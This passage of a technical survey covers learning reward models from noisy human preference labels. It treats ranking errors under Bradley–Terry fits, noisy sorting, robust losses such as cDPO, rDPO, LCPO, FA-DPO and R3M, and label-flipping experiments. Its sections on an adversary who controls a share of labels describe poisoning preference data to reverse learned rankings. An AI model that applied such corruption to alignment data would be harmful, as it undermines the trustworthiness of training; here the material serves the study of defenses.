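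In a simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of comparisons with random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share they altered. In about half of the altered pairs, a slight majority prefers the worse response, so the experiment adds some systematic error as well as ambiguity. But if the altered pairs are a random selection, these errors cancel out across similar prompts. With 80% of pairs altered, an original preference of 90% becomes 58% on average, which still favors the better response. Errors from a preference for longer responses that annotators share would not cancel out.

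### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A classifier that can give every item its own score sides with the majority on each one, as the previous section explained. A reward model lacks this freedom, however large its neural network is. An item is a pair of responses, but the scores belong to single responses, so the gaps have to add up:

r(A) − r(C) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)).

This restriction can reverse a ranking even when the majority vote is correct for every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The table gives made-up vote shares and the Bradley–Terry model that best fits unlimited labels drawn from them. The gap implied by the votes is the log-odds, which is the gap we would get by fitting that pair alone.

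| Pair | Share of the data | Votes for the better response | Gap implied by the votes | Fitted gap | Fitted vote for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 47.5% | 51% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 60% |
| B and C | 47.5% | 99% | 4.60 | 2.20 | 90% |
| A and B | 5% | 99% | 4.60 | −1.80 | 14% |

The fit puts B 1.8 above A, although 99% of annotators prefer A. No flip rate exceeds 49%, so this is Massart noise.

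To check the result, set C's reward to zero and call the other two a and b. At the lowest average loss, the model must predict the right overall number of wins for each response, which requires

0.475(σ(a) − 0.51) = 0.05(0.99 − σ(a − b)) = 0.475(0.99 − σ(b)).

The solution is a = 0.40 and b = 2.20, with an average loss of 0.494. Any rewards that rank A equal to or above B have a loss of at least 0.569.

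The model treats a close vote as evidence of similar quality, so it places A next to C based on their 51% vote. In this example, that vote is close because the pair is hard to judge. The votes on B and C place B far above C, and therefore far above A. The direct comparisons of A and B contradict this, but they make up only 5% of the data. More labels in the same proportions would not correct the ranking. If comparisons of A and B made up more than about 20% of the data, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, the fit would rank A first. With equal shares for all three pairs, it would place A 0.76 above B.

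Pukdee and colleagues proved that the shares matter much less when the labels follow Bradley–Terry. The best fit then recovers the true vote on every pair in the data, and the shares affect only how many labels this takes. In their simulations, after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted vote shares were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for data that violated the model and 2.8 points for data that followed it.

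Bradley–Terry holds automatically if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

If every pair in the example instead has a flip rate of 20%, the fitted rewards are 1.54 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C, which is the right order. With three responses, uniform noise gives the right order whatever the shares are, as long as every pair appears in the data.

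With four responses, even uniform noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and every comparison has a 20% chance of being flipped. Comparisons between A and B make up 5% of the data, and the rest is split equally among A and D, B and C, and C and D. The comparisons of A and D imply a score gap of 1.39. Those of B and C and of C and D each imply the same gap, which puts B 2.77 above D. In the best fit to all the data, B scores 0.30 above A.

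Under the Bradley–Terry model, votes are more lopsided when the two responses are further apart in quality, but with uniform noise, the vote between the best and worst responses is no more lopsided than the vote between two responses ranked next to each other.

### A small gap or a high flip rate

Ranking errors like these would disappear if the learner knew which votes were close because the pair was hard to judge. The votes themselves do not contain this information. Suppose, as in the two-layer models described earlier, that annotators form Bradley–Terry preferences and a further error then reverses the answer with probability e. The share of votes for A is

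e + (1 − 2e) · σ(r(A) − r(B)).

A 60% vote for A fits all of these explanations:

| True reward gap between A and B | Further flips | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | 39% | 60% |
| −1 | 72% | 60% |

If e can differ between pairs, each new pair adds another unknown, and extra labels only measure the 60% more precisely. An upper limit on e below 1/2 rules out the last row, so the votes determine which response is better, but not by how much. Without a limit on e, the votes can't identify the better response.

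A constant e is easier to detect because the gaps between scores have to add up. Suppose A scores 1 above B, B scores 1 above C, and e is 10% everywhere. The higher-scored response then gets 68.5% of the votes in each neighboring pair, and A gets 80.5% against C. Without further flips, Bradley–Terry would predict 82.5% for A against C from the votes on the neighboring pairs. This two-point shortfall takes many labels to measure, and it is evidence of extra noise only if the rest of the model is correct, since a hard pair could produce the same shortfall.

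Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result for models in which the noise belongs to single responses. Annotators' opinions of a response follow a Gaussian distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The share who prefer the first of two responses is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Doubling every r and every s leaves all votes unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of either. Bradley–Terry avoids the ambiguity by fixing the amount of noise in advance, and can then express disagreement only as a smaller gap.

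Their solution is to collect two absolute judgments about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of annotators who place the response above the lower threshold τ₁ and the upper threshold τ₂. With z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂),

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of annotators place a response above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one, then r = 1 and s = 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, r is still 1, but s is 2.

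Absolute judgments separate quality from disagreement only if they are free of shared bias, since a shared tendency to rate longer responses higher would raise r here too. Most preference datasets contain no absolute judgments, so Fang and colleagues derived them from existing reward models or from language models acting as judges. Any errors these models share with the annotators remain in the data.

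A small set of trustworthy labels can provide an independent check on the noisy ones. *CleanRM* (2026) uses such a set for ratings of single responses, with two flip rates that can differ from one response to the next. Of these remedies, only trustworthy labels can expose a systematic error, and only on items similar to those they cover. Privacy noise is a special case because the developer who adds it knows its rate exactly.

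### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

A learner that needs only the order of items can avoid estimating the gaps between them. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) assumes n items with an unknown true order. The learner sees one answer for each pair, and each answer is independently correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ. This is Massart noise with η = 1/2 − γ. The learner cannot ask about the same pair again, which is similar to having an annotator with a fixed opinion who would only repeat the first answer.

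Their method looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary answers, but under their noise model, their algorithm solves it in polynomial time with high probability. However, the exponent in its running time grows in proportion to 1/γ⁴ as γ shrinks. A version that chooses its comparisons as it goes needs only about n log n of the roughly n²/2 possible comparisons.

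The best order cannot match the true one exactly, because the relative position of two neighbors depends largely on a single unreliable answer. But with high probability, the average item is out of place by at most a constant number of positions, regardless of the list's length n, and no item is off by more than a constant multiple of log n.

The proof compares the true order with a rival that ranks k pairs differently. The rival wins only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong. The probability of that is at most

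e^(−2kγ²).

At a flip rate of 20%, γ is 0.3, and an order that differs from the true one on 100 pairs has a probability below 2 in 100 million of fitting the noisy comparisons better. The number of orders within a given average distance of the true order grows slowly enough that Braverman and Mossel can rule out all the distant ones together.

Choosing the order that contradicts the fewest labels also gives the right answer in the three-response example. The order A, B, C agrees with 76% of the labels, while the Bradley–Terry order, B, A, C, agrees with 71%. If the majority is right on every pair, the true order agrees with the most labels on average, however often each pair appears. Under this method, a close vote is weak evidence about the order and does not indicate how far apart the two responses are in quality.

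Noisy sorting is possible because every pair's flip rate is limited. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) has more general conditions but still requires each comparison to favor the truth on average. If annotators consistently overrate one long response, it will win its comparisons with many better ones and can end up far above its true position. Independence matters less, because the 2007 proofs can also cover dependent errors, provided each answer remains correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ whatever the other answers are.

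The method suits a fixed list with many comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard of 130 language models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, by contrast, each response usually appears in only one comparison, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared by generalizing from features of the responses, which noisy sorting does not use.

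Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, combine noisy sorting with a few numerical scores to predict values for new items. Their algorithm ranks all n items from noisy comparisons, uses m direct but noisy scores to assign values along the ranking, and gives a new item the value of its nearest neighbor. If the true values change smoothly with d ≥ 4 features, the mean squared error is about

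m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of scores needed for a given accuracy does not depend on d, but the number of items to rank grows exponentially with it. With 10 features, halving the second term takes 32 times as many items.

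## Training losses built on noise models

Ordinary preference training explains every contrary label by a small reward gap. If a label contradicts a gap of 10, the logistic loss is about 10, so one slip of attention can outweigh many ordinary labels. Paul Christiano and co-authors allowed for such slips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of agents playing games and controlling simulated robots. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this adds a flip rate of 5% to the Bradley–Terry model. If g is the reward gap that the model assigns in favor of the chosen clip, the loss is

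−log(0.9 · σ(g) + 0.05).

This loss never exceeds 3.0, however strongly the label contradicts the model's prediction. For a general flip rate η, the loss is −log((1 − 2η)σ(g) + η), called the *mixture loss* below because it mixes the probabilities of an unflipped and a flipped label. Later methods weaken the assumption that every comparison has the same known flip rate.

### One known rate for all comparisons

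In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed *conservative DPO* (cDPO), which treats each label as right with probability 1 − η and wrong with probability η. Write ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) for the logistic loss on the label as given and ℓ(−g) for the loss on the reversed label. The cDPO loss is

(1 − η) · ℓ(g) + η · ℓ(−g).

The cDPO loss uses label smoothing, a common remedy for overfitting. Chowdhury and colleagues relate it to the mixture loss through Jensen's inequality. The log of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logs, so the cDPO loss is never below the mixture loss.

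Their own method, *robust DPO* (rDPO), starts from a different requirement. Averaged over the random flips, the loss should equal the ordinary loss on the clean label. Let A be the loss on a label and B the loss on its reverse. The requirement gives two equations, one for each possible clean label:

(1 − η)A + ηB = ℓ(g) and (1 − η)B + ηA = ℓ(−g).

Solving them gives the rDPO loss:

A = ((1 − η) · ℓ(g) − η · ℓ(−g)) / (1 − 2η).

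rDPO subtracts a share of the reversed label's loss, whereas cDPO adds one. The derivation doesn't depend on the form of the loss ℓ, so the correction also works for reward models and other losses.

Suppose η is 0.2 and the model gives the right label a probability of 74%. The ordinary loss is then 0.30 on the right label and 1.35 on the reversed one.

| Loss | On a right label (80%) | On a flipped label (20%) | Average |
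|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| cDPO | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| rDPO | −0.05 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

Only rDPO reproduces the clean loss of 0.30, and Chowdhury and colleagues count the failure to do so as a drawback of the mixture loss and cDPO. For finding the right rewards, however, the location of a loss's minimum matters more than the loss's value. If 90% of clean preferences favor response A and a fifth of all labels are flipped, 74% of the labels favor A. With unlimited labels, ordinary training learns the 74%, while both rDPO and the mixture loss recover the 90%. cDPO learns 64%, because it smooths labels that the noise has already smoothed. The true reward gap is 2.2, while ordinary training finds 1.05 and cDPO finds 0.59, though all four losses still rank A first.

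cDPO is therefore better understood as protection against overfitting than as a correction for noise. Since ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g, the two DPO variants simplify to

cDPO: ℓ(g) + ηg

rDPO: ℓ(g) − ηg/(1 − 2η).

On a single label, the cDPO loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1 − η, which is a gap of 1.39 at η = 0.2. The rDPO loss has no minimum on a single label. At η = 0.2, each extra unit of gap lowers it by at least a third of a unit, so a model flexible enough to fit each label separately can keep lowering its loss by growing more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones. The loss's unbiasedness on average can protect against this only when the model has to fit many labels with the same parameters.

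Chowdhury and colleagues compare the methods by the weight of a single label in training, which is how strongly the label shifts the gap in its own favor. The table gives this weight at η = 0.2 and adds the mixture loss to the comparison.

| Model's probability for the label | Ordinary | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
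| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

In rDPO, every label produces a larger gradient than in ordinary DPO. Flipped labels therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction, but correct labels also push harder and are the majority. The mixture loss gives almost no weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. This limits the damage from accidental labeling errors, but if the model has confidently learned a mistake, the labels that could correct it also get almost no weight.

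The guarantee for rDPO covers log-linear models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of d fixed features. If the weights are bounded and the flip rate is known, the error in the learned weights after n labels is of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2η).

Reaching a given accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. Uniform noise had the same effect in classification.

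The formula leaves out a factor 1/γ, where γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible gap. This factor is 22 if gaps can reach 3, and 150 if they can reach 5. It grows because near-certain comparisons give little information about the exact size of a gap. Getting from accurate weights to a good language model also requires *coverage*, meaning that the responses in the dataset vary in every direction of the feature space. When the sample might lack coverage, the original proof guarantees only that the lost reward shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improved this rate to 1/√n for the same loss, so halving the lost reward takes 4 times as many labels. For neural networks, the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues contains a term that does not vanish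 as n grows.

Zhou and colleagues also found a simpler way to write the rDPO loss. Let z be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and replace it with

(z − η)/(1 − 2η).

At η = 0.2, the labels 1 and 0 become 1.33 and −0.33. If the first response is the right answer, the new label averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, which is the clean label's value. The label z appears in the logistic loss only in the term z · g, so the average loss also equals the loss under the clean label.

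### When the assumed rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues treat η as known in their proofs and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Either way, every comparison gets the same value. Suppose that the loss assumes η but the actual flip rate of an item is q. If the first response is the right answer, the corrected label averages

((1 − q) − η)/(1 − 2η) = 1 − q′, with q′ = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

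Ordinary training on labels with a flip rate of q′ would have the same average, so on this item rDPO behaves like ordinary training with q′ in place of q. When q equals η, the correction removes all the noise. When q also includes the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, that randomness remains. For example, at a reward gap of 1 with 10% further flips, q is about 32%, and the correction returns it to the Bradley–Terry rate of 27%.

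A developer who knows the average error rate in the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons might set η = 0.195. The table shows the result. It also shows the best gap in favor of the better response if each pair could have its own gap and unlimited labels.

| Group | Actual flip rate q | Effective rate q′ | Best gap, ordinary | Best gap, cDPO | Best gap, rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | −24% | 2.9 | 1.2 | no limit |
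| Hard | 40% | 34% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Misleading | 80% | 99% | −1.4 | −0.8 | −4.8 |

A real flip rate cannot be negative, but q′ is negative here because annotators are more accurate on easy pairs than the loss assumes. At an assumed flip rate of 19.5%, even a unanimous preference should produce only 80.5% agreement, but the observed agreement is 95%. The average rDPO loss on an item is ℓ(g) + q′g, so with q′ = −0.24 it falls by almost 0.24 for each further unit of gap, without limit. The gap stops growing only if the weights are bounded, some other penalty applies or training ends. In DPO, a gap that keeps growing means that the language model makes the chosen response far more likely than the rejected one, relative to the reference model, although the evidence supports a gap of only 2.9.

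The mixture loss is minimized by the same gaps as rDPO. Its failure on easy pairs is milder, because the loss levels off and its gradient towards larger gaps shrinks.

The correction makes the misleading pairs worse. It treats the minority of right labels as the expected noise and removes nearly all of their influence, which turns an 80% majority for the worse response into 99%. No other η below 1/2 would reverse that majority, because q′ is above 1/2 whenever q is. A cautious developer could set η at or below the lowest flip rate of any item, so that no effective rate is negative. With η = 0.05, the three effective rates are 0%, 39% and 83%, but the correction then does little for the hard pairs, which have most of the removable noise.

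### Learning the rates from the labels

Methods that estimate flip rates during training avoid this guess. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (LCPO; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate rate for each annotator. It adapts Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates when the right answers are unknown. LCPO uses *expectation–maximization*, alternating between estimating whether each label matches the annotators' collective preference and refitting the model to those estimates.

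In the expectation step, the method computes the probability w that a label is right. If p is the model's current probability for the label and η the annotator's current flip rate,

w = p(1 − η) / (p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η).

With η = 0.1, w is 99% for a label to which the model assigns a probability of 95%, 90% for one at 50%, and 32% for one at 5%. In the maximization step, the method trains on the given label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. It then sets each annotator's flip rate to the average of 1 − w over their labels. To save computation, the practical version starts at η = 0.1 and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest batch's average.

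The negative gradient of the weighted loss with respect to the gap is w − p, which equals that of the mixture loss with the same η. LCPO is therefore close to the 2017 loss, but it learns a rate for each annotator instead of using a fixed 5%.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. They assume that the preference model already gives the true probabilities and that these are not all 50%. In practice, the model learns its probabilities from the same labels. Suppose it has learned the annotators' habit on the misleading pairs and gives the worse response a probability of 80%. With η = 0.1, the labels that favor the worse response then get w = 97% and the correct labels get 69%, so the method would give less weight to the labels that could correct the model.

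The error rate also depends on the annotator, not the item. The datasets in the main experiments don't record who made which choice, so Cao and colleagues used a single virtual annotator. They argue that a pool of people with different error rates is equivalent to one person with the average rate. This equivalence holds only if developers assign the work at random.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary from item to item. Their Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) assumes that annotators first form a Bradley–Terry preference, which some outside influence then reverses with probability η(x). It uses the mixture loss with that rate:

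−log((1 − η(x)) · p + η(x) · (1 − p)).

A logistic regression estimates η(x) from the average and absolute difference, across the two responses, of three quantities: length, log-probability under the language model, and implicit DPO reward. The assumption is that long or improbable text is harder to judge, and that a small reward difference means the two responses are hard to tell apart. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so training begins with a warm-up phase in which the regression learns from the language model's early predictions. The two models then alternate, each training for a few dozen batches at a time.

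The estimated rate can exceed 1/2. At 1/2 a label has no effect, and above it the label pushes the model towards the response the annotator rejected. FA-DPO could therefore correct a systematic error. Given the true rates of 5%, 40% and 80% for the three groups in the dataset, it would favor the better response in all of them if the preferences before flipping were right.

Xu and colleagues prove two results about the method, each of which assumes what the other concludes. The first is that the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones if the flip rates are correct and none equals 1/2. The second is that gradient descent on the regression converges quickly to the true flip rates if the preference model is already exact, the features are varied enough and no preference is too close to 50%. Neither result shows that the two models will reach the right answer together if both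 start out wrong.

The FA-DPO loss stays the same if p becomes 1 − p and η(x) becomes 1 − η(x), so it cannot distinguish between these two solutions. A limit of 1/2 on the flip rate would remove this ambiguity, but FA-DPO has no such limit. It relies instead on its starting point, and so on what the language model has learned by the end of the warm-up.

The choice of features also limits the regression. All six numbers stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the regression receives the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. Suppose that annotators err 60% of the time when the shorter response is better and never when the longer one is. If both cases are equally common and the other features don't separate them, the regression can at best assign a 30% error rate to every such pair. The formula for a mismatched rate then gives (0.6 − 0.3)/0.4 = 75% when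 the shorter response is better, so the correction would strengthen the preference for length.

### A few errors of any kind

Instead of estimating probabilities of error, a method can assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a few deviate from it in arbitrary ways. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison an offset δ, so that the probability of its label is σ(g + δ). A positive offset attributes the label to something other than the reward, such as an annotator's bias or malice. With free offsets the method, called R3M, could explain any label this way and would learn nothing, so it adds a charge for them:

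−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1.

A charge on absolute values, known from the Lasso method in statistics, tends to set many of the offsets to exactly zero. The best offset for a given gap is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0).

With λ = 0.2, the first term is 1.39. A label that agrees with a gap of 2 gets no offset, and one that contradicts a gap of 3 gets an offset of 4.39. Training alternates between computing offsets with this formula and updating the reward model as usual, so the offsets add almost no computing time.

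When the best offset is substituted back into the R3M loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the gap is 1 − p, as in ordinary training, but capped at λ, where p is the probability the model gives the label. A label that contradicts a gap of 10 therefore produces no larger a gradient than one that contradicts a gap of 1. Unlike with the mixture loss, the gradient from an implausible label never fades towards zero, so a steady stream of contrary labels can still change the model's ranking.

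When many labels disagree, the cap does not change which response scores higher. For the easy, hard and misleading pairs in the dataset, the best gaps at λ = 0.2 are 4.5, 1.9 and −2.9. In each group, R3M follows the majority more confidently than ordinary training does. A preference for length that all annotators share also violates R3M's assumption that few pairs need an offset, because almost every pair of responses with different lengths would need one.

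The theorem for R3M concerns a finite list of prompts and responses, with m combinations in total. If at most k of the n comparisons have offsets, and the offsets are bounded, the mean squared error of the estimated gaps is at most a constant times

(k + m)/n.

If 100 of 10,000 labels are corrupted, the fraction of corrupted labels, k/n, is 0.01. It falls to 0.0001 if the dataset grows to a million labels while k stays at 100, but remains 0.01 if 1% of the new labels are also corrupted. Bukharin and colleagues therefore promise accurate rewards only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset.

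But the theorem covers only a case in which R3M is equivalent to ordinary training. The objective is the average logistic loss over the n comparisons plus λ times the sum of the offsets, and the theorem sets λ = 1/n. Each unit of offset then adds 1/n to the objective but reduces the average loss by less than 1/n, because the slope of the logistic loss is below 1 in magnitude. The best offsets are therefore all zero, which leaves the ordinary logistic loss with bounded rewards. The nonzero offsets that make R3M robust in practice require a smaller λ, which the theorem does not cover.

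### A fixed share of labels under an adversary's control

If an adversary can change a share c of all labels, collecting more labels cannot remove all of the error. Suppose the two responses in a pair have a true reward gap of 0.41, and 60% of honest labels favor the better one. By changing a tenth of the pair's labels, the adversary can make the split even, whichever response is better. With c = 1%, it can do this to a tenth of all pairs. If nothing else in the data connects these pairs to the rest, a learner can only guess which response is better in each, and loses about 0.02 in reward per pair, averaged over all pairs. Hiding a larger gap takes more changes, but never more than half of a pair's labels. If the gaps are 5, c = 1% is enough for only about 2% of pairs, but the average loss rises to 0.05.

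Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, whose first version dates from 2024, protect against an adversary who may alter the compared items as well as the labels. They fit the reward model by *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which looks for the reward model and the set of (1 − c)n comparisons that fit each other best. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

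1. Keep the share 1 − c of comparisons whose labels the current reward model considers most likely.
2. Refit the reward model to those comparisons.

The algorithm stops when the fit improves by less than c². Because the adversary can also insert unusual items, the algorithm first rescales the features using a robust estimate of their spread and filters out extreme cases. Under its weaker coverage assumptions, the method then keeps every reward function that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well even under the least favorable of these functions.

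With enough data, only the loss of reward due to corruption remains. Its size depends on how well the data cover the features. The table leaves out all factors other than c.

| What the data must cover | Remaining loss | Reduction when c falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | c · e^√(log(1/c)) | 41-fold |
| Directions that the target policy uses, under an additional coverage condition | √c | 10-fold |
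| Directions that the target policy uses | c^(1/4) | 3.2-fold |

Trimming removes labels to which the model assigns low probability, but these labels may be correct. In the dataset of 1,000 comparisons with c = 19.5%, trimming can discard every label that contradicts the correct reward model, but it can also discard every label that contradicts a model that reproduces the annotators' shared mistakes. The remaining labels then give no reason to prefer the correct model.

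For an adversary who can change only labels, Zhou and colleagues obtained a better dependence on c without trimming. They analyzed the rDPO loss with its rescaled labels and found a remaining error of order √c/γ in general. If the data cover every feature direction, the error is of order c/γ, and they conjecture that this dependence on c is the best possible. They also found a mistake in the 2024 proof by Mandal and colleagues, which omitted the factor 1/γ. The corresponding bound in the 2026 version has a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors. Because such factors can be large, these guarantees are useful mainly for showing how the error scales. For example, when c = 1% and the largest gap is 5, √c/γ is 15, three times that gap.

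The same analysis covers data in which developers have added random flips for privacy. With the privacy parameter at 1, randomized response flips 27% of labels, and the correction turns the labels 1 and 0 into 1.58 and −0.58. An adversary who reverses a stored label moves the corrected label by 2.16, while one who reverses the answer before the privacy step moves it by only 1 on average, because the random flips shrink the change and the correction restores it. The bound on the remaining error is therefore 2.16 times as large when corruption comes after the privacy step. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this factor is unavoidable with full coverage, but that a better method could reduce the factor to its square root without full coverage.

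A developer who uses rDPO to correct for ordinary annotator errors faces the same trade-off. Setting η to 0.4 multiplies the effect of each deliberately changed label by 5, so a loss that corrects strongly for random noise is more sensitive to noise that is not random.

A bounded loss limits how much one wrong label can add to the training loss. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues replace the logistic loss with the squared difference between the model's probability and the label. This never exceeds 1, whereas the logistic loss is 4.6 for a label to which the model gives a probability of 1%. The square loss also works with the labels rescaled for privacy and, unlike the rDPO loss, has a lower bound. The paper's guarantees extend beyond log-linear models to general classes of predictors. Under random flipping, the lost reward shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Under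 Huber contamination, part of the loss in reward again remains no matter how much data is added.

An adversary with a fixed number of flips is weaker than one with a fixed share. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that learns while it acts. In each of K episodes, a person compares the agent's attempt at a task with the same reference attempt. The adversary sees the honest label and may reverse it, up to C times in total. The agent's goal is a high average reward over the worst share a of its attempts, for example the worst tenth, which matters when rare failures are costly. For d features and a known environment, the total regret over all episodes is at most of order

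(d/κ) · √(K/a) + dC/(κa),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, where κ, like γ, is the lowest slope of the function that turns gaps into preferences.

The method gives less weight to a comparison when the agent has little experience with its combination of features, because a false label could do the most damage there. It fixes the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot use that label to influence it. It also needs an upper limit on C in advance. Focusing on bad outcomes makes corruption more harmful, because the adversary can concentrate all its flips on the few attempts that count. For the worst tenth of attempts, the second term is 10 times as large as for the plain average, while the first is only 3.2 times as large.

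Dividing the regret bound by K gives a bound on the regret per episode. With 100 flips in total, C/K falls from 1% after 10,000 episodes to 0.01% after a million, so the flips add less and less to the per-episode bound. If the adversary can instead reverse 1% of all labels throughout training, that bound never falls below a constant times 0.01 · d/(κa).

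## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In a label-flipping experiment, researchers treat the labels of a preference dataset as correct and reverse some of them by a chosen rule. They train models on the original and the altered labels, then compare the models on test data without added flips. Because they choose the rule themselves, the comparison shows how a given pattern of errors affects training, but not whether annotators make errors in that pattern.

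The original labels contain errors too. An automated check by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in five public datasets. If labels are wrong with probability a and an experimenter reverses each one with probability e, the total flip rate is

a + e − 2ae.

With a = 20%, adding 20% gives a total of 32%, because some of the flips correct an existing error.

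Test labels from the same source also contain errors, which shrink the measured differences between models. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model agrees with 80% of them, and a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 74%, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. A model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes can score higher than the perfect model.

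### Uniform flips

Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by testing rDPO, their correction for a constant flip rate, on a task where software determines the correct labels. They took the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of IMDb film reviews and had GPT-2 Large, an early language model, write four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each pair counted as better. The team kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, reversed each label with 40% probability, and trained the model on 10,000 pairs to write positive reviews.

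The table shows the average sentiment score of the reviews that the trained models wrote. The second row uses a separate reward model with the same three losses.

| Training | Ordinary loss, no flips | Ordinary loss, 40% flips | Label smoothing, 40% flips | rDPO correction, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

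The spread of the scores implies that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.88 means about 12% were negative. By the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule, 10,000 labels with a flip rate of 40% are about as useful as 400 clean ones. Ordinary DPO did fairly well with the noisy labels, which suggests the task needs few labels.

Part of rDPO's lead may come from stronger training. When 40% of the labels are flipped, 60% still favor the better review. Given unlimited labels, ordinary DPO would settle at a gap of 0.41 and cDPO, the version with label smoothing, at 0.08, while rDPO would keep increasing the gap. A larger gap moves the language model further from its starting point, as does lowering β, the strength of the penalty for drifting. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra movement from that of better handling of wrong labels.

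Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's dialogues, but did not flip any of the labels. They tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on the dataset's own test labels. With Llama-2-7B as the language model and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. This test is more realistic, but the true error rate is unknown, so it cannot show whether rDPO did better because it corrected errors.

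In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added varying amounts of noise to HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate one response against another on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They replaced some of the labels with levels drawn at random from all seven. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, learns both the reward gaps and the thresholds that divide these gaps into levels.

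A random level favors the wrong response three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences. The table gives these shares and the scores on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
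| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The scores decline gradually and reach chance level only when every label is random. Theory predicts this, because random replacement weakens a correct majority without reversing it. When 75% of the labels are random, a quarter of the original signal remains, so the 8,677 training comparisons carry about as much information as 540 clean ones.

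Small differences in the table mean little, because scores did not always fall as more labels were replaced. The RewardBench score for reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619 with half of the labels replaced, but rose to 0.724 with three quarters replaced and was still 0.668 when all the labels were random. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested only their own method with noisy labels, so the results do not show whether an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model would have done worse.

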